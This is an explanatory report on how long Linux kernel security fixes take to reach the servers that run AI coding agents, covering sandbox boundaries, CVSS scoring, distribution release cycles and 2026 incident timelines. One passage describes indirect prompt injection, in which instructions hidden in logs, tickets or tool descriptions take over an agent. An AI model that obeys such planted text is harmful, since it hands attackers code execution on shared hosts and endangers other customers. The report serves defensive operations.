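# Patch delays and AI-written exploits: how exposed are the servers that run AI agents?

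## What is the patch gap, and why does it matter for servers that run AI agents?

The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix for a security flaw and a given machine starting to use it. Until then, the machine is vulnerable to anyone who knows about the flaw, and releasing the fix usually makes more people aware of it. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, says the gap ends when the fix reaches the user's own device. A fix that has only passed from one supplier to another does not yet protect users.

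The patch gap exists on every computer, but it matters especially on servers that run AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands and code, and no human has reviewed much of that code. A few layers of system software keep one customer's agent away from another customer's data, and a flaw in one of those layers can remove the separation.

### What lies beneath a coding agent

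When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent may copy the project to a rented server, install the libraries the project needs, run the tests, edit a file and run the tests again. Commercial services already work this way. In cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commands and file edits run by default in an isolated virtual machine that Anthropic manages. OpenAI offers agents a Linux workspace with command-line tools, installs whatever packages the customer lists, and leaves outbound internet access on by default. Its smallest workspace has one virtual processor and 1 GB of memory, so a modern server has room for a great many of them.

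Agents need broad permissions to be useful. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, gives the examples of installing a compiler and repairing a project's dependencies, and notes that work stalls if a person must approve every command. Operators therefore usually let the agent do nearly anything inside a boundary and rely on that boundary to contain it.

The first part of that boundary is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program on a Linux server depends on it for memory, files and access to devices. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, promises that the kernel lets ordinary users keep their files, memory, running programs and communications private from one another, and that it prevents anyone without special privileges from altering its own memory or settings. The kernel's developers treat a bug that breaks one of these promises as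 a security breach. Such a breach is serious because anyone who gains control of the kernel has authority over everything on the machine.

A container is an isolated group of programs with its own view of the files and resources on a machine. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls containers "a form of operating system virtualization". Containers start quickly and use few resources, but all the containers on a server share the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a threat model for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, concludes that one kernel vulnerability is enough for a program to escape its container. This is true only of the worst kernel flaws, and many of the others allow no more than a crash or a small leak of data.

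A virtual machine adds a second boundary. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine (the host) into virtual machines (the guests), each with its own kernel. Code that takes over a guest's kernel controls only that guest. To reach the host, it needs another flaw that allows a guest-to-host escape. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts fast enough for short jobs. Firecracker, a common choice for agents, leaves out simulated hardware such as USB and PCI buses, and according to Fly.io's explainer *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* this leaves less code open to attack.

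A host that runs Firecracker microVMs still has its own Linux kernel to patch, as well as the kernels inside its guests. This is because Firecracker relies on KVM, which, as Nagashima explains, provides virtualisation from within the Linux kernel.

### Why a local flaw is urgent on an agent host

Security teams commonly sort flaws by where the attacker has to start. An attacker can exploit a remote flaw from elsewhere on the network, often without an account. A local privilege escalation flaw gives full control of a machine to an attacker who can already run programs on it as an ordinary user. On most servers, the attacker must first get that access some other way, perhaps with a stolen password.

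The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) usually rates a local flaw below a network flaw that does the same damage. It scores flaws from 0 to 10, largely by adding a figure for damage to a figure for ease of attack. In version 3.1, a typical local flaw that gives an ordinary user full control gets about 5.9 for damage and 1.8 for ease, which rounds up to 7.8, or "high". A flaw that does the same damage across the network, with no account needed, gets 5.9 for damage and 3.9 for ease, for a score of 9.8, or "critical". An operator who patches the highest-scoring flaws first will reach the local flaw later.

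Those two points are misleading on an agent host, a server on which agents run commands and code, often for many customers. They are deducted to account for the difficulty of getting code onto the machine, but running other people's code is the service the host sells.

An attacker's most direct way into a server that runs agents is to become a customer, then upload a hostile program or have an agent run one. Daytona rents out sandboxes, closed-off workspaces in which agents run code. When researchers published Copy Fail, a local Linux kernel flaw with a score of 7.8, in April 2026, the company stopped accepting new customers until it had protected its whole fleet, which took less than 12 hours. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the pause was meant to keep an attacker from opening a new account and using the flaw. The company's tests had shown that code inside a sandbox could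 reach the flaw and affect data visible to other customers on the same machine. The tests produced no escape to the host itself, and the company found no evidence of an attack in its logs.

An honest customer can also bring in hostile code without knowing it. Coding agents routinely install packages, which run with the agent's permissions. If someone has tampered with one of the project's indirect dependencies, the agent installs the tampered code along with the package that needs it.

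An attacker may even succeed just by getting the agent to read something. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will come across during its work, and the agent follows them. Podala Narasimha mentions log lines, support tickets and the descriptions of software tools as possible hiding places, and assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker control of every later action of the agent. This design assumption includes no estimate of how often injections succeed, but it is sensible for a host with thousands of sessions, where a single success puts the attacker's code on the machine.

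However the code arrives, it runs as an ordinary program on the server, which is the starting point a local privilege escalation requires. Advice on Copy Fail followed the same reasoning. Sophos, a security company, told customers to prioritize multi-tenant Linux hosts and container platforms. Although the flaw and its score were the same on every kind of server, Theori, the company behind the discovery, rated agent sandboxes and build servers as high priority and ordinary single-tenant servers as medium, according to a summary by Borecraft (2026).

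### From report to reboot

A flaw in Linux normally passes through six stages before a server is safe from it: the report, the upstream fix, the stable release, the distribution package, the installation, and the reboot or live patch. Different people control each stage.

The patch gap begins when someone finds the flaw and tells the developers. According to *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the finder should privately email the maintainers of the affected code with the range of affected versions and a way to reproduce the problem. AI has already changed this stage. According to the same document, anyone who used AI to find a bug should treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

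The developers then write a fix and add it to the main Linux source, called upstream. If the flaw is still secret, they may agree to an embargo, a period in which only those preparing the fix know about it. The kernel's security team allows an embargo of up to 7 days from the start of the release process, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to accommodate testing and large rollouts. It releases fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. There is therefore little reason to embargo a bug found with AI, so the companies that ship Linux get less time to prepare.

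Few servers run the newest upstream kernel. Maintainers copy important fixes into the stable kernels, older branches that they still maintain, and the flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number at this point. The number is a public identifier for the flaw and gives little indication of how dangerous it is. *CVEs*, also in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that this is often unclear when the fix goes in, so the team gives a number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security issue. Many of those flaws are in code that a particular server never uses. The developers recommend taking every released change instead of picking out individual fixes.

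Distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat maintain their own versions of the kernel, and must then adapt, test and package the fix for each. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", when a fix exists but the organisations that supply users have not yet included it in their products. Meanwhile, an operator can do little except wait or switch off the affected feature.

Once the package is available, the remaining delay comes from the operator. The kernel developers exclude outdated kernels from their threat model and hold administrators responsible for keeping systems current.

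Installing the package puts the new kernel on the disk, but the old one keeps running in memory. The server still needs either a reboot, which interrupts every agent session that the operator has not first moved elsewhere, or a live patch, which changes the running kernel in memory. Willis describes the gap as ending when the user installs the update, but for a server's kernel it lasts until the reboot or live patch. Until then, an inventory of installed packages can show the machine as fixed when it is still vulnerable.

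### What a public fix gives away

Linux is open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the public tree. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, but a fix typically changes only a few, and those lines show where the mistake was and how the developers corrected it. An attacker targeting machines without the fix no longer has to search the whole kernel for a flaw. Developers cannot avoid this, because they have to publish a fix for anyone to use it.

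For a time, the volume of kernel changes partly hides security fixes from attackers. The kernel's security team does not mark or announce these fixes, as the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman writes in Linux Kernel Monkey Log's *Linux CVE assignment process*, and the repair for a dangerous flaw sits among thousands of ordinary ones. The volume also makes it hard for defenders to tell which updates are urgent. The CVE announcement makes the fix easier to find because it ties a security label to one specific change.

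Project Zero gives a supplier 90 days to repair a flaw. If the supplier meets that deadline, the team allows 30 days for users to install the update before it publishes the technical details. The fix is already public during those 30 days, so the delay protects users only to the extent that attackers find it slow or expensive to work out the details from the fix. AI models that can read code could make that work faster and cheaper.

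### Disclosure, exploit and attack

Three other events have no fixed place among the six stages. Disclosure is when a description of the flaw becomes public. The first exploit is the first code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. It differs from a proof of concept, which may only show that the flaw is real, for example by causing a crash. The first attack is the first use of an exploit against a real victim.

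An exploit can exist before the fix. The kernel's security team welcomes working exploits in private reports because they help developers understand the bug. Disclosure can also come before distributions have packaged the fix. Attackers can even exploit a flaw before anyone reports it. A flaw that attackers use before it is disclosed or fixed is called a zero-day. Once a flaw is public, it is called an n-day, and the patch gap mainly involves n-days.

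Public records of attacks are incomplete. The best-known is the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy, regardless of its severity score. US federal agencies must fix listed flaws by set dates under CISA's binding directive *BOD 22-01*, and many private companies use the list to decide what to patch first. The date of a listing shows when CISA had enough evidence to act, which may be days or months after the first attack.

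An agent host's exposure depends on two intervals. Patch latency is the time from a fix's public release to the day a given machine is running it. Time to exploit is the time from disclosure or patch to the first known attack. Laboratory tests of AI models measure only the time from a patch or advisory to a working exploit, with no victim involved. If an exploit becomes available 3 days after the fix and the server reboots into the new kernel on day 20, the server is exposed for 17 days. If the exploit appeared on day 25 instead, the server would already be protected against it.

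In both cases, the measured delay depends on the starting date. Researchers studying patch latency may measure from the upstream fix, the stable release, or the day a distribution offers a package. A server that looks slow when measured from the upstream fix can look prompt when measured from the day the package became available, even though it was rebooted on the same day.

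## How long does a Linux fix take to reach the kernel a server runs?

A Linux fix that has been accepted upstream still has to reach the older kernel branches and the distribution's own kernel before it becomes an installable package. Some fixes complete both steps within days, while others take most of a year. Writing the fix accounts for little of that time. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) found that the median fix for a kernel flaw with a CVE number adds four lines and removes two. They concluded that most of the effort goes into diagnosing the flaw and coordinating the fix across branches.

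### Who passes the fix along

Kernel maintainers keep two kinds of older branch: stable branches, which last two or three months, and long-term branches, which last for years. Most server distributions build on a long-term branch. Both kinds get a new release every week or two, so a fix rarely waits long once a maintainer has chosen it for a branch.

The slow part is choosing which fixes the older branches need. Maintainers look through a few hundred upstream changes a day to find them, according to *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Developers can help by labeling a fix with the change that caused the bug, or with a request to include the fix in the stable branches. About 40% of the changes that end up in long-term branches have neither label. For those, maintainers use a neural network called AUTOSEL to separate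 likely bug fixes from new features, then check by hand whether each branch needs the fix.

The distribution takes over from there. Ubuntu is a convenient example because it publishes its procedures and schedules. Under its *Kernel security and update policy for post-release trees*, Ubuntu's kernel developers pull in each update from the matching upstream branch for as long as they support a release. According to Ubuntu, its security team sorts flaws by urgency before the new kernel goes through a cycle of building and testing, then checks that the finished kernel contains the right fixes and publishes the security notices.

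Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has changed the length of that cycle more than once. According to its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement* (SRU stands for "stable release update"), urgent flaws, customer requests and faulty updates very commonly disrupted a three-week cycle and delayed the fixes already in the queue. Canonical replaced it with a four-week cycle for ordinary updates and a two-week cycle for flaws rated critical or high.

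Under that system, a flaw's rating could change the wait for its fix by weeks. Canonical (2026) scheduled one regular cycle to begin on 22 June and the next on 3 August, with the second due for release in the week of 31 August. A fix for a medium-rated flaw that missed the June cycle by a day would have taken about ten weeks to be released. A fix for a high-rated flaw could have gone into one of the security releases due two and four weeks before that regular release.

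In September 2026 Canonical changed its kernel release schedule again, this time to a two-week cycle. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* attributes the change to the "exponential growth of AI-driven CVEs". The cycles overlap, so a new kernel comes out every week (Linuxiac, *Ubuntu Kernels Move to Weekly Releases for Faster CVE Fixes*, 2026). Operators who cannot wait two weeks can install a kernel that Canonical has not finished certifying, which Pogorelec calls a fast lane (*Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*, 2026).

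### Measured delays before 2024

Li and colleagues measured how long these steps took. They examined 584,000 changes in long-term branches and in 21 kernel branches from eight distributions, and questioned 23 maintainers. They left out Red Hat because it does not publish the development history their method requires.

They defined patch delay as the time between a fix appearing upstream and appearing in the distribution's source code. They also measured patch rate, the number of fixes a distribution takes per day. Delay alone would make a distribution that takes few fixes look better than it is, because a fix it never takes has no delay to measure.

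The first step, from upstream into the long-term branches, was usually quick. About 5% of fixes took more than 100 days to reach the three newest branches, compared with 15% to 25% for the older ones. Many of the slow fixes were ones that maintainers took out of order. They seem to have passed over these at first and picked them up once someone realised they mattered. Half of the fixes taken out of order took more than 100 days, while every fix taken in order arrived within 80. Between 73% and 81% of the fixes taken in order had one of the two labels, compared with 26% to 40% of those taken out of order.

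Distributions differed much more from one another:

| Distribution | How it takes fixes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arch, Fedora | Move to a newer major kernel every two to three months | Almost all fixes within 100 days of upstream |
| Android | Copies batches from a long-term branch | 78% of those within a day of the long-term branch, the rest much later |
| Amazon Linux 2 | Moves to each new version of a long-term branch | All of those within 25 days of the long-term branch |
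| Ubuntu 18.04 | Copies batches from stable and long-term branches, picks some fixes from upstream | 20% of batch fixes later than 150 days |
| Oracle | Copies batches from a long-term branch, picks some fixes from upstream | About 20% of batch fixes more than 100 days after the long-term branch |
| SUSE | Follows a short-lived stable branch, then picks fixes from upstream | About 20% of all fixes more than 300 days after upstream |

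SUSE was slow to deliver fixes but had the highest patch rate. Its 4.12 kernel received about 35 fixes a day, while Amazon's 4.14 kernel received 14. Debian had the lowest patch rate, with about 17 fixes a day on its 5.10 kernel, compared with 25 in the long-term branch of the same version. Debian took fixes only for the parts of the kernel that it enables. Li and colleagues call this risky because the settings can change, but it has little effect on a server running Debian's kernel as supplied.

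Because Arch and Fedora take every upstream change quickly, they also pick up every new upstream bug. SUSE's branches picked up roughly 14% to 18% of those bugs, and Ubuntu's 5.4 kernel picked up about 7%.

The delays at Ubuntu and Oracle were long because both went long periods without copying any batches of fixes. The longest gap was 144 days at Ubuntu and 233 at Oracle. Ubuntu's maintainers told the researchers that the company had been busy with other important tasks, which they did not specify. During Ubuntu 18.04's gaps, however, its developers individually picked 1.7 CVE fixes per day, compared with 0.58 at other times. Across the distributions, CVE fixes that developers picked directly from upstream arrived an average of 74 days before they reached the long-term branches.

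So the figures for all fixes overstate the delay for flaws already recognised as security problems. They are a better estimate of the delay for fixes that nobody had labelled as security fixes, some of which also repair exploitable flaws.

Li and colleagues' data come from before the kernel project began assigning CVE numbers to its own vulnerabilities, and before AI models were finding many kernel vulnerabilities. The data are a baseline for how the patching process worked when there were fewer vulnerabilities to handle.

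### How old are kernel flaws when developers fix them?

Przymus and colleagues studied the period since then, collecting 6,464 CVEs in six long-term branches, from version 5.4 to 6.12. They found both an introduction date and a fix date for 32,857 combinations of flaw and kernel version.

They used survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here, a flaw "survives" for as long as it remains unfixed. The estimated share of flaws still unfixed at age *t* is

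Ŝ(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ), multiplied over every age *t*ₖ up to *t* at which developers fixed a flaw,

where *n*ₖ is the number of flaws still unfixed just before age *t*ₖ and *d*ₖ is the number fixed at that age. If 100 flaws are still open at 1,000 days and developers fix 10 of them that day, the running estimate falls by a tenth. The median lifetime is the age at which the estimate reaches one half.

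The overall median was 1,976 days, or about 5.4 years. Branch medians ranged from 1,112 days in version 6.12, the newest, to 2,677 days in version 5.4, the oldest.

Przymus and colleagues measure these lifetimes from when a developer first adds the flawed code to the kernel, which may be years before anyone notices the flaw, so they shouldn't be read as patch delays. Copy Fail, the flaw that led Daytona to stop accepting new customers, dates from a change made in 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice to the university's staff and students. By this measure it lasted more than eight years, although developers fixed it nine days after learning of it.

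The researchers did not start from the CVE date because the Linux project often assigns a CVE number long after fixing a flaw, which makes that date a poor sign of when a kernel became vulnerable. Their own starting dates are also rough, because Linux's present development record begins in April 2005 and many old flaws can be traced only to its first entry. The 32,857 cases also exclude flaws that a branch never fixed, which could make the older branches look better than they are.

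Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer branches get fixes sooner and advise operators to move to them. The association they find between a branch's age and the lifetime of its flaws is modest, at 0.13 on a scale from −1 to +1. Part of it would exist even if maintainers fixed every branch on the same day. Linux 5.4 came out in November 2019, so most of its flaws were already more than four years old when the project began numbering them in 2024. Version 6.12 came out five years after 5.4 and also contains much younger flaws, which lower the median lifetime for that branch.

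Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring from the upstream fix, and they also found shorter delays in newer branches. But the newer branches were already quicker to receive fixes in their first year, which suggests that maintainers' methods had improved. Moving to a recent branch is still sensible, but it is less clear how many days it saves after a fix becomes public.

Przymus and colleagues also found almost no association between a flaw's CVSS severity score and its lifetime (−0.01). "Critical" flaws had a longer median lifetime (2,115 days) than "low" ones (1,562 days). They infer that developers do not use these scores, which mostly come from outside the project, to set priorities.

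That may be true, but the lifetimes are weak evidence for it. Most of a flaw's lifetime passes before anyone knows about it, and until then nobody can hurry to fix it, however severe it is. The scores also vary too little to be much use. Over 95% of the flaws are described as local, easy to exploit, and needing only an ordinary account and no action by another user. In version 5.4, 1,438 of the 1,488 scored flaws were local. Nearly all the scored flaws are therefore the kind that CVSS underrates on an agent host.

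### Fourteen new numbers a day

On 13 February 2024, the kernel project became responsible for assigning its own CVE numbers. Between 2006 and 2018, Linux received about 84 a year. Since the change, the project has published an average of 14 a day, or roughly 5,000 a year, according to Przymus and colleagues.

The 60-fold rise in kernel CVE numbers came from a change in how they are assigned, not from code becoming 60 times worse. Outside researchers and companies used to request a number when they thought a bug was a security problem. Now three or four senior kernel engineers review every change that enters a stable release and vote on whether it qualifies under the project's broad rule. As of 2025, the team deliberately gave no severity ratings, because the same bug might be harmless in a refrigerator and serious in a data centre.

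This made the record more complete but each entry less informative. A company whose policy is to investigate every kernel CVE now has about 100 a week. At 15 minutes each, that takes more than three hours a day, before anyone adapts or tests a fix. Sorting by CVSS score does not help much when most of the flaws have nearly the same description. Some operators still have to start with that score because FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires the CVSS base score as the original risk rating.

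Kees Cook, a kernel developer quoted by Przymus and colleagues, sees two ways to run a kernel with the known flaws fixed. An operator can do the work of putting each new stable version into production, or it can examine every fix and choose those that matter for its own systems. Distributions with long support periods mostly choose fixes for their customers, and they can misjudge a flaw or notice it late. Two flaws from 2026 show how long this can take.

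### Copy Fail, by date

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) affected most Linux systems released since 2017 and could let a program escape from its container.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the upstream fix |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | The finders report the flaw to the kernel's security team | −9 |
| 1 April | The fix enters the upstream kernel | 0 |
| 22 April | The flaw receives its CVE number | 21 |
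| 29 April | The finders disclose it publicly | 28 |
| By 30 April | A working exploit is public | 29 |
| 1 May | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 30 |
| 3 May | Canonical starts a release cycle early to produce fixed Ubuntu kernels | 32 |
| 2 July | Ubuntu publishes a fix for its Xilinx kernel | 92 |

The kernel developers fixed the bug quickly, and whoever published the exploit was quick too. Most of the time passed between those two steps. For three weeks, the fix was public without a CVE number, so distributions that chose fixes by CVE number had nothing to alert them to it. Another week passed before disclosure made the danger clear. UCLA calls the exploit a proof of concept, but it reliably gave full control of the distributions its creators tested it on.

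Ubuntu had no fixed kernel ready for its affected releases at that point. Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) announced that the kernel team had brought its next security cycle forward to 3 May and would release the kernels as soon as they were built and tested. In the meantime, Ubuntu's security team issued an update that switched off the flawed part of the kernel. It could do this because that part is a separate module, which many servers don't need.

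The early cycle began 4 days after disclosure and 32 days after the upstream fix. Operators are safer planning around the longer figure, because an attacker who follows upstream changes could have started work on 1 April. People still disagree about whether someone should have warned the distributions before 29 April.

Ubuntu's fixes arrived on different days because it ships many variants of its kernel, for different clouds and kinds of hardware, and each needs its own package. Ubuntu's *USN-8499-1* (2026) covers the variant for Xilinx systems, which received its fix 64 days after disclosure. Few agent hosts are likely to run that variant, but operators who read that Ubuntu has a fix still need to check that it covers the variant they run.

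### The TCP flaw of October 2026

The second flaw, CVE-2026-98432, was in the code that sets up ordinary internet connections. It had been in the kernel since version 4.4, released in 2016, and an attacker could reach it over the network without an account. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and the kernel project fixed it upstream and in every maintained stable branch. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-98432* dates the CVE record to 15 October.

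On 27 October, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had written an exploit for the flaw that gave a remote attacker full control of servers using Multipath TCP. Anthropic did not publish the exploit code. Two days later, Debian, Oracle, SUSE and Amazon had shipped fixed packages for at least some of their kernels, but Ubuntu and Red Hat had shipped none, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026).

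Red Hat's delay seems to have begun with its severity rating. The kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.8, but Red Hat rated it 5.9, or "moderate", on its public page and listed the fix as deferred. Other distributors also scored it lower than the kernel team did, at 8.1 or below. Red Hat then raised its score to 9.8 and released fixed kernels for versions 8, 9 and 10 of its system on 1 November, according to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026). That was 17 days after the CVE record appeared, but only 3 days after Red Hat still listed the fix as deferred. Unless its engineers had already started work, most of the 17 days passed before Red Hat decided to treat the flaw as urgent, and building and testing the kernels took at most 3 days.

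Ubuntu's delay, by contrast, came from testing, as its security team had already given the flaw high priority. On 2 November, Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* announced that fixed kernels for the three newest long-term releases were in a testing channel, which machines do not install from by default. The newest ordinary release, 26.10, already had its fix. Canonical was still testing the long-term kernels on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices and gave no release date.

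*Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that many users were angry, partly because Debian had shipped its fix weeks earlier. Sneddon suggests that Canonical's new release system, introduced to speed up security fixes, caused the delay because every kernel now goes through a fixed testing period. The dates fit that explanation. A two-week cycle starting on Monday 19 October, the first Monday after the CVE record appeared, would have ended on 2 November. Lin (2026), a blogger, wrote on 6 November that Ubuntu had finally fixed the flaw. If Lin's post is a fair guide to the release date, the fix came about 22 days after the CVE record and 10 days after Anthropic's announcement, which is roughly the timing to expect from the new system when nobody makes an exception.

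Administrators also had no simple way to protect servers while waiting for the update. Red Hat published a firewall rule on 30 October but warned that it could not fully prevent exploitation and might break some programs. Traffic between containers on the same host could bypass the rule, a serious limit when the neighbouring containers belong to strangers. Some advisers recommended turning off Multipath TCP, but Canonical replied that the flaw was not specific to that feature and that only the update would fix it.

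An operator of Ubuntu servers could therefore install a kernel that Canonical had not finished testing, or remain exposed until the tests were complete. Operators of many rented servers did not yet have that choice, because on 3 November Ubuntu still listed its cloud kernels as work in progress, and releases 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04 had no fix in any channel.

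## How long do servers stay unpatched once a fixed kernel is available?

The few large operators that publish figures take between a week and a month to get a kernel fix running on all their servers. A neglected server can stay unpatched for years. The delay for a typical server is much harder to estimate, because most public data on patching covers other software.

### Installed but not running

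Kernel patching lags behind other software mainly because it requires a reboot. An operator can update a web server or database by restarting only that program, but a kernel update requires restarting the whole machine. According to Tiger Computing's *The Reboot Requirement*, many servers had the fix for Copy Fail installed but were still fully exploitable, though the company doesn't say how many.

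In September 2026, Cyberdine Systems, a small Swiss web host, discovered that a kernel fix was on one of its servers' disks but not running, because nobody had rebooted the machine for nearly three years. The company rebooted it on 22 September and resolved to keep such delays short. Its *Fragnesia CVE-2026-46300* reports that when it checked again on 1 November, a newer kernel was already waiting for a reboot on that server, and four were waiting on another server that held customers' websites. The company concluded that a resolution without a fixed date lasts about six weeks.

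A scanner that reads only package versions would have marked Cyberdine's server as fixed on the day of the installation. A reliable check has to identify the running kernel and compare its full version with the distribution's security notice. The main version number is not enough. Many distributions copy a fix into an older kernel and leave that number unchanged, according to FORSMILE's *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog.

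### Why operators put off reboots

Operators need spare capacity to move work off a server before rebooting it, so they can restart only a small share of their fleet at a time. Long agent sessions make this harder than short ones, which operators can let finish.

The new kernel may also break something. Dumitraș (2015), who studies software updates, describes a conflict between updating at once for security and first checking, for reliability, that nothing depends on the old version. This conflict arose in December 2014, when the security team at EGI, a European computing grid for researchers, told computing centres to deal with a critical kernel flaw by Christmas Eve (EGI CSIRT, *Alerts/Linux-2014-12-17*, 2014). The newest kernel seemed to have problems with a type of high-speed network that some centres used, and one centre had to build its own patched version of the older kernel.

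In 2026, reasons to reboot came unusually close together. Researchers disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April. By 8 May, Dirty Frag, a group of related kernel flaws, had a public exploit, and Fragnesia followed on 13 May. All three let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The kernel update for Dirty Frag did not fix Fragnesia, according to Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*, so an operator who had rebooted promptly for Dirty Frag soon had to reboot again.

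In September, CISA added three kernel flaws to its KEV catalogue (Arghire, 2026, *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*). Almost every Linux server that accepts connections needed an update and a reboot to fix October's TCP flaw (Heaton, 2026, *Linux fixed this server flaw on 11 October. Check your distribution has*). NoisyTCP, which followed in November, lets an outsider crash a server. Bailey (2026), in *CVE-2026-99288 NoisyTCP*, notes that it does not let an attacker run code, but a crash takes down every container on the host.

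Linux 6.12 received its Fragnesia fix in release 6.12.91 and its NoisyTCP fix 26 releases and about six months later, in 6.12.117. An operator who wanted to run every release would have rebooted about once a week.

### What large operators report

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites from data centres in 330 cities, has published the most detailed account. *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* (Arges, Zaman and Islam) describes the company's patching routine and its response to one emergency. Meta engineers gave figures for live patching in *Kernel Live Patching (KLP) at Scale*, a talk at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference. Cyberdine's data cover only two servers but include exact dates.

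| Population | Clock starts | Clock ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's edge servers, routine updates | A reboot cycle begins | All have restarted | 4 weeks |
| Cloudflare's fleet, Copy Fail | Public disclosure | A temporary block is in place | Just over 1 day |
| Cloudflare's fleet, Copy Fail | Public disclosure | Reboots into a fixed kernel begin | Just under 5 days |
| Meta, millions of servers, live patches | Rollout begins | Rollout ends | About 1 week; hours at full speed |
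| Two Cyberdine servers | Last reboot | Check on 1 November 2026 | 40 and 80 days, with newer kernels still waiting |

None of these figures is a median or a half-life, but Cloudflare's routine allows an estimate. If it restarts its edge servers at an even pace over 28 days, the share still on the old kernel after *t* days is

*S*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/28.

Half of Cloudflare's servers would have the new kernel 14 days after the reboots begin. That estimate excludes the time Cloudflare has already spent building the kernel and testing it in separate data centres.

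Cloudflare builds a new kernel about once a week from the long-term branches. It relies on fixes usually reaching those branches weeks before a flaw becomes public, so that its servers are patched by then. This failed with Copy Fail because the fix, although a month old, had not yet reached the branch that most of its servers used.

The company's engineers first tried to switch off the vulnerable part of the kernel, but this conflicted with other software in a test data centre, so they reversed it. Overnight they drafted a small program that blocked access to the vulnerable part for everything except the one internal service that needed it, and they rolled it out the following evening. Meanwhile, the fix reached their branch and they built a new kernel.

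Reboots into that kernel began on 4 May at the normal pace, and staff manually restarted the servers whose turn that week had already passed. Arges and colleagues give no completion date, but at the normal pace the last edge servers would have restarted around 1 June, 33 days after disclosure. The temporary block protected them in the meantime, so Cloudflare was exposed for much less time than it ran the old kernel.

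Meta's figures for live patches show how quickly a company can distribute a kernel fix without restarting anything, though Meta had the advantage of millions of similarly configured machines. Replacing the full kernel seems to take Meta longer. On its largest type of ads server, a move from Linux 6.4 to 6.9 took about three weeks to reach global scale and settle (Meta, 2026). That change was for performance, so Meta had less reason to hurry.

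These companies are probably much faster than average, since few operators whose servers run for years without a reboot give talks about it. Cloudflare built its reboot system on the view that long uptimes are bad. *Embrace Fleet Reboots and Make Them Boring*, USENIX's summary of a talk by a Cloudflare engineer, presents monthly reboots as a way to avoid machines running for a thousand days.

### Deadlines on a research grid

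EGI is closer to an agent host than Cloudflare is, because scientists run their own programs on its machines. Because these users already have local access, the grid's software vulnerability group, EGI SVG (2025), rated a local kernel flaw as critical even though its CVSS score of 7.8 made it only "high".

EGI gives computing centres seven calendar days after an advisory to fix a critical flaw or block it. EGI SVG (2026) sent its advisory for Dirty Frag on 8 May, with a deadline of 00:00 on 16 May. EGI SVG sent its advisory for Fragnesia on 13 May, with a deadline of 21 May. Centres that ignored either advisory risked suspension from the grid.

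A centre could meet these deadlines without running a fixed kernel. Both advisories allowed a temporary block or the closure of the affected service instead, which was necessary because some distributions had no fixed kernel yet. The seven-day deadline therefore limits how long EGI tolerates exposure, but it does not measure how long its machines take to reboot.

Even learning of a flaw can take time. University of Manchester Research IT (2026) reports that its team saw a grid advisory about Copy Fail on a Thursday night, the day after disclosure. Someone had forwarded the original advisory earlier, but the email system had rejected it as malware.

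The workload has grown too. In the months after 1 September 2025, EGI SVG sent 20 advisories or alerts, ten of them for critical flaws, and few people were funded to do the work.

EGI CSIRT's *EGIPakiti* describes EGI's monitoring tool, which reports the packages installed on each machine and the kernel it is running. Regular records of these would be enough to calculate a half-life for kernel fixes.

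### How to measure a whole population

*The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 paper by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, provides a model for such a calculation. It tracked the spread of patches for 1,593 flaws in ten common applications, including web browsers, Adobe Reader and Word, across 8.4 million Windows computers over five years. The data came from people who had agreed to share records from their Symantec security software.

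The researchers separated two delays. The patching delay runs from the disclosure of a flaw to the release of a patch, and the deployment delay runs from that release to the patch's installation on vulnerable machines. They measured deployment with survival analysis, the method that Przymus and colleagues later applied to kernel flaws. Here a computer "survives" for as long as it remains vulnerable, and the half-life is the time until only half of the computers are still vulnerable.

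Nappa and colleagues grouped flaws that were fixed by the same new version. For each group, they used the program files on each computer to tell whether it had a vulnerable or fixed version, and tracked how the number of vulnerable computers fell. The median time for half of the vulnerable computers to be patched was 45 days. It was 24 days for software developers' computers and 18 days for security analysts'.

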